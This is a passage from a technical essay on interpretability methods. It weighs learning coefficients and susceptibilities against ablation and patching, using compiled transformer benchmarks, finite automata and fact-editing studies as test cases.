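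*Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (2026) separates two issues that are easy to confuse in such plots. The strength of the pull towards the trained weights sets the scale at which the loss is sampled, so different strengths can give different results that are all correct. Chain length determines whether the estimate at a given scale is stable. The paper recommends measuring at several scales to find features that persist, and checking separately that longer chains give the same answer. Its tests on toy models used 100,000 sampling steps, far more than Baker and colleagues used for their per-token values, and discarded the first 30%.

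In deep linear networks, where researchers can calculate the true coefficient, *From Global to Local* found that plain SGLD tended to underestimate it at more degenerate solutions, where the weights have more freedom, and that two adaptive samplers tended to overestimate it at less degenerate ones. More freedom generally means a lower coefficient, so both errors would exaggerate the difference between low and high coefficients without reversing their order. If the same happens in transformers, this supports Wang and colleagues' decision to trust the order of their estimates but not the values.

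Even when a sampler estimates the learning coefficient correctly, the coefficient measures only how tightly the data constrain the weights, so two heads with the same coefficient could perform completely different computations.

### Circuits known by construction

A more neutral test would use networks built to carry out a known algorithm. *Tracr* (2023) describes a compiler that turns short programs into transformer weights. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to those of a transformer. The program specifies what each part of the compiled network does, so researchers don't have to discover it by experiment.

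Even then, which parts belong to the circuit can depend on the type of ablation. Miller and colleagues give the example of a compiled model that calculates what proportion of the preceding characters are "x". Its only working attention head receives token positions through a connection from the input. These positions are the same for every text, so replacing them with those from another text changes nothing, but replacing them with zeros destroys information the head needs. The connection is therefore part of the circuit under zero ablation but not under resample ablation.

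Earlier researchers had included the connection in the circuit they treated as correct, then tested three circuit-finding algorithms based on resample ablation. None fully recovered that circuit. When Miller and colleagues adapted two of the algorithms to work on connections and scored all three against the circuit defined by resample ablation, all three recovered it perfectly.

A learning coefficient would probably agree with zero ablation here. Changing the weights that read the positions would change where the head attends, and therefore the output. The data therefore constrain those weights, even though the information they read never varies. A benchmark that used resample ablation to define the circuit could count this correct result as an error.

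Compiled networks are also unusually tidy. *InterpBench* (2024) provides more realistic transformers, trained to carry out the same computations as compiled ones. In outline, the method swaps part of a network's activations between two inputs and trains the network to give the output the program would give after the same swap. The collection contains 85 such transformers, plus one trained on a simplified version of the indirect-object circuit. These networks have up to four attention heads per layer, while compiled ones usually have one or two, so some heads can be left out of the circuit.

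The benchmark slightly favours patching because the training relies on swapped activations. A head outside the intended circuit could still supply a constant output that the network needs. Swapping that output between two inputs would have no effect, but the head's weights would be constrained, and zero ablation would damage the network's performance. A researcher who finds a high learning coefficient for a head outside the circuit should check whether its output is constant before counting the result as a false alarm.

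Making more networks of this kind is not easy. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) applied the same training to 30 more combinations of model and task, and only eight passed its check. It notes that there is no established way to find a unique or provably correct circuit in an ordinary transformer. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (2025) includes ordinary language models, but it has to score proposed circuits in them by intervention.

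Nobody appears to have published scores for learning coefficients or susceptibilities on any of these benchmarks. Doing so would take fairly little compute because the networks are small, but it would require testing many of them. If three of a network's eight heads belong to the circuit, a random ranking puts those three at the top one time in 56, so success on one network would be encouraging but not conclusive.

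### Susceptibilities of finite automata

The closest existing test uses much simpler machines. In *Interpretability for Turing Machines*, Snikkers, Salazar and colleagues (2026) computed susceptibilities for finite automata, which read a string one symbol at a time and move between a few states. The automata have to accept strings of As and Bs that contain an A, and strings of 0s and 1s that contain a 0. Each has a start state, an accepting state, a rejecting state and two intermediate states.

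The study covers 38,019 automata that all give the right answers on the test strings. We therefore cannot distinguish them by their behaviour on those strings, but we can see exactly how each one works from its transition table, which lists what the automaton does on reading a given symbol in a given state. To make the method applicable, Snikkers and colleagues allow small errors, so that each transition becomes a probability distribution over the next state. The response matrix has a row for each of 28 strings and a column for each of 15 transitions.

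In some automata, accepted and rejected strings never share an intermediate state. Snikkers and colleagues prove that, for these automata, the block of the response matrix with accepted strings as rows and the transitions used by rejected strings as columns has a rank of at most 2, so every row is a combination of the same two patterns. The same is true with accepted and rejected exchanged. The two blocks had ranks of 1 and 2 in one such automaton, compared with 4 and 5 in one where accepted and rejected strings do share intermediate states. Over the whole collection, the estimated ranks correctly distinguished the two kinds of automata.

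They also tested for symmetry. Some automata stay the same when A is swapped with 0 and B with 1, in some cases with the two intermediate states swapped as well. Swapping the corresponding rows and columns of the response matrix should then leave it unchanged. In five examples, the mismatch on a scale from 0 to 1 was between 0.005 and 0.040 where the automaton has the symmetry, and between 0.192 and 0.297 where it doesn't.

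This is good evidence that susceptibilities can reflect internal structure that a machine's answers don't reveal. The evidence isn't independent, since three of the four authors were at Timaeus for most of the work. It also doesn't show that the method would work as well in transformers, where sampling is much harder and nobody can check the result against a transition table.

The same automata also show why a single susceptibility is hard to interpret. Snikkers and colleagues use essentially the same estimator as Baker and colleagues, with one average over changes to the component $C$ and another over changes to everything:

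$$\chi = -\langle L(\ell_x-L)\rangle_C + \langle L\rangle_C\,\langle \ell_x-L\rangle_{\text{all}}.$$

Suppose that the automaton never uses transition $C$ when it reads string $x$. Changing only $C$ then has no effect on that string, so its loss $\ell_x$ stays at zero, and the formula becomes

$$\chi = \langle L^2\rangle_C + \langle L\rangle_C\left(\langle \ell_x\rangle_{\text{all}}-\langle L\rangle_{\text{all}}\right).$$

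This explains the rank of 2. One pattern is the same for every string, and the other follows $\langle \ell_x\rangle_{\text{all}}$, which measures how fragile the string's result is when all the transitions can change.

As an invented example, let $\langle L\rangle_C = 0.2$, $\langle L^2\rangle_C = 0.06$ and $\langle L\rangle_{\text{all}} = 1$. If $\langle \ell_x\rangle_{\text{all}}$ is 0.5 for one string and 1.5 for another, their susceptibilities are −0.04 and +0.16. In Baker and colleagues' terms, the transition expresses one string and suppresses the other. But the automaton doesn't use the transition for either string, so replacing it would not change either result. Standardising the column would shift and rescale the susceptibilities but not remove the difference between them.

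The response matrix as a whole can therefore correctly show how a machine is organised even when its individual entries are not reliable evidence of which parts the machine uses. This could plausibly explain the small transformer results too, where susceptibilities recovered the induction circuit but did not match the ablation deltas.

### How far built circuits resemble learned ones

A method could succeed on built circuits and still fail on learned ones. A compiled network has no training history, so researchers can't use it to test whether a learning coefficient correctly shows when a circuit formed. It also has no training data, so researchers have to choose the distribution that the susceptibilities depend on. InterpBench's transformers are trained, but their training imposes the circuit instead of letting it develop.

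*Tracr* suggests a more realistic alternative, which is to use circuits that researchers have reverse-engineered from ordinary networks, such as the induction circuit. But researchers established these circuits largely by intervention, so using them as the standard assumes that interventions give correct results.

Built networks could include some of the complications of learned ones, such as redundancy. A researcher could overwrite an unused head with a copy of a used head in the same layer, then halve the output weights of both. If the unused head contributed nothing, the network's predictions would stay the same, and the researcher would know that the two heads each supply half of the original head's output. Scoring both methods before and after the change would show how well each handles redundancy.

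Failure on built networks would count heavily against a method, because these networks are the easiest case. Success on them would make the method's results in a model such as Pythia-1B more credible, but ablations on that model would still be necessary.

### The precedent of editing facts

A similar conflict arose in research on editing facts in language models. Causal tracing is a form of activation patching that adds noise to a prompt and then restores clean activations in one layer at a time. The layers where this brings back the right answer seem to be where the model retrieves the fact. An edit changes the weights of a layer so that the model gives a different answer. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase et al., 2023) found that causal tracing did not predict where editing worked best, although one would expect edits to work best in the layers it identifies.

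Both measurements can be right. Tracing shows which activations carry a fact when the model answers a particular prompt. Editing shows which weights a researcher can change to produce a new answer. A layer may override a fact that it doesn't normally supply. Similarly, an ablation can show that a prediction depends on a head, while a susceptibility shows how the head's weights respond to a change in the data.

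The editing result shows that two valid measurements can disagree, but it doesn't show that per-token susceptibilities and ablation are both valid. Researchers can confirm that an edit worked by asking the edited model about the fact. Nobody has yet confirmed per-token susceptibilities for single heads in a comparable way, so their disagreement with ablation could still come from noise or from the estimator.

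### Matching the test to the claim

Which measurement to believe therefore depends on the claim. The table uses the two induction heads of the small transformer as examples:

| Kind of claim | Example | Test that would settle it | Insufficient alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use on an input | The network needs 1:6 to predict the second "Voss" | Ablate or patch 1:6 on that text, with a stated replacement value, alone and together with likely substitutes | A negative susceptibility |
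| Constraint by the data | Code constrains 1:6 more tightly than 1:7 | Estimate both learning coefficients on code at several scales, with samples that preserve the predictions | A larger ablation effect on code |
| Response to changed data | More code in training would change 1:6 more than 1:7 | Continue training with more code, repeat with several seeds, and compare both heads with a control run | A larger susceptibility to code |
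| Time of formation | 1:7 forms before 1:6 | Ablate each head at successive checkpoints in several runs, then delay one head and see whether its date moves | A turn in a learning coefficient curve |

A susceptibility is insufficient for the claim about changed data because it concerns the local posterior, not the outcome of further training.

*Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) tested a related measure, the Bayesian influence function, in a toy model. It compared an example's estimated influence over the course of training with the change in loss after retraining without it. The correlation between the two changed smoothly with the sampler's settings, so a small error in the settings should not ruin the result. An equivalent test for susceptibilities would be to leave out a group of tokens, retrain, and compare the change in each head with the predicted change.

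When two measurements seem to contradict each other, a researcher can look for an explanation in this order:

1. Check the noise. Repeat the estimate with independent chains, longer chains and several strengths of the pull towards the trained weights. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* advises paying more attention to the effective number of independent draws than to the total. If the correlation between draws falls by a factor of 0.9 with each step, 400 draws are worth only about 21 independent ones.
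2. Check for redundancy. Ablate the head together with others that might replace it. If the effect appears only in the joint ablation, the single ablation missed the head's role.
3. Check the data distribution. Compute both measurements on the same tokens, then on a different kind of text. In Pythia-1B, learning coefficients and ablation effects agreed much better on bracket strings than on natural text.
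4. Check the replacement value. Repeat the ablation with zeros, averages and outputs from other texts. If only zero ablation disagrees with the developmental measure, the constant part of the head's output is the likely cause.

The check for noise comes first because noise can look like any of the other explanations. The check of the replacement value comes last because choosing the right value requires a precise claim, which the earlier checks help to provide.

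For head 1:4, this would mean confirming that its positive susceptibilities for repeated pairs appear in independent chains, ablating it together with the other layer-1 multigram heads, measuring both effects on more than one legal passage, and using mean ablation instead of zero ablation. If the conflict remained, the ablations should decide whether 1:4 suppresses repetition, because that is a claim about how the model uses the head. The susceptibilities could still correctly indicate that repeated text affects how tightly the data constrain the head's weights. Sampling again with more repeated text in the data would test that.
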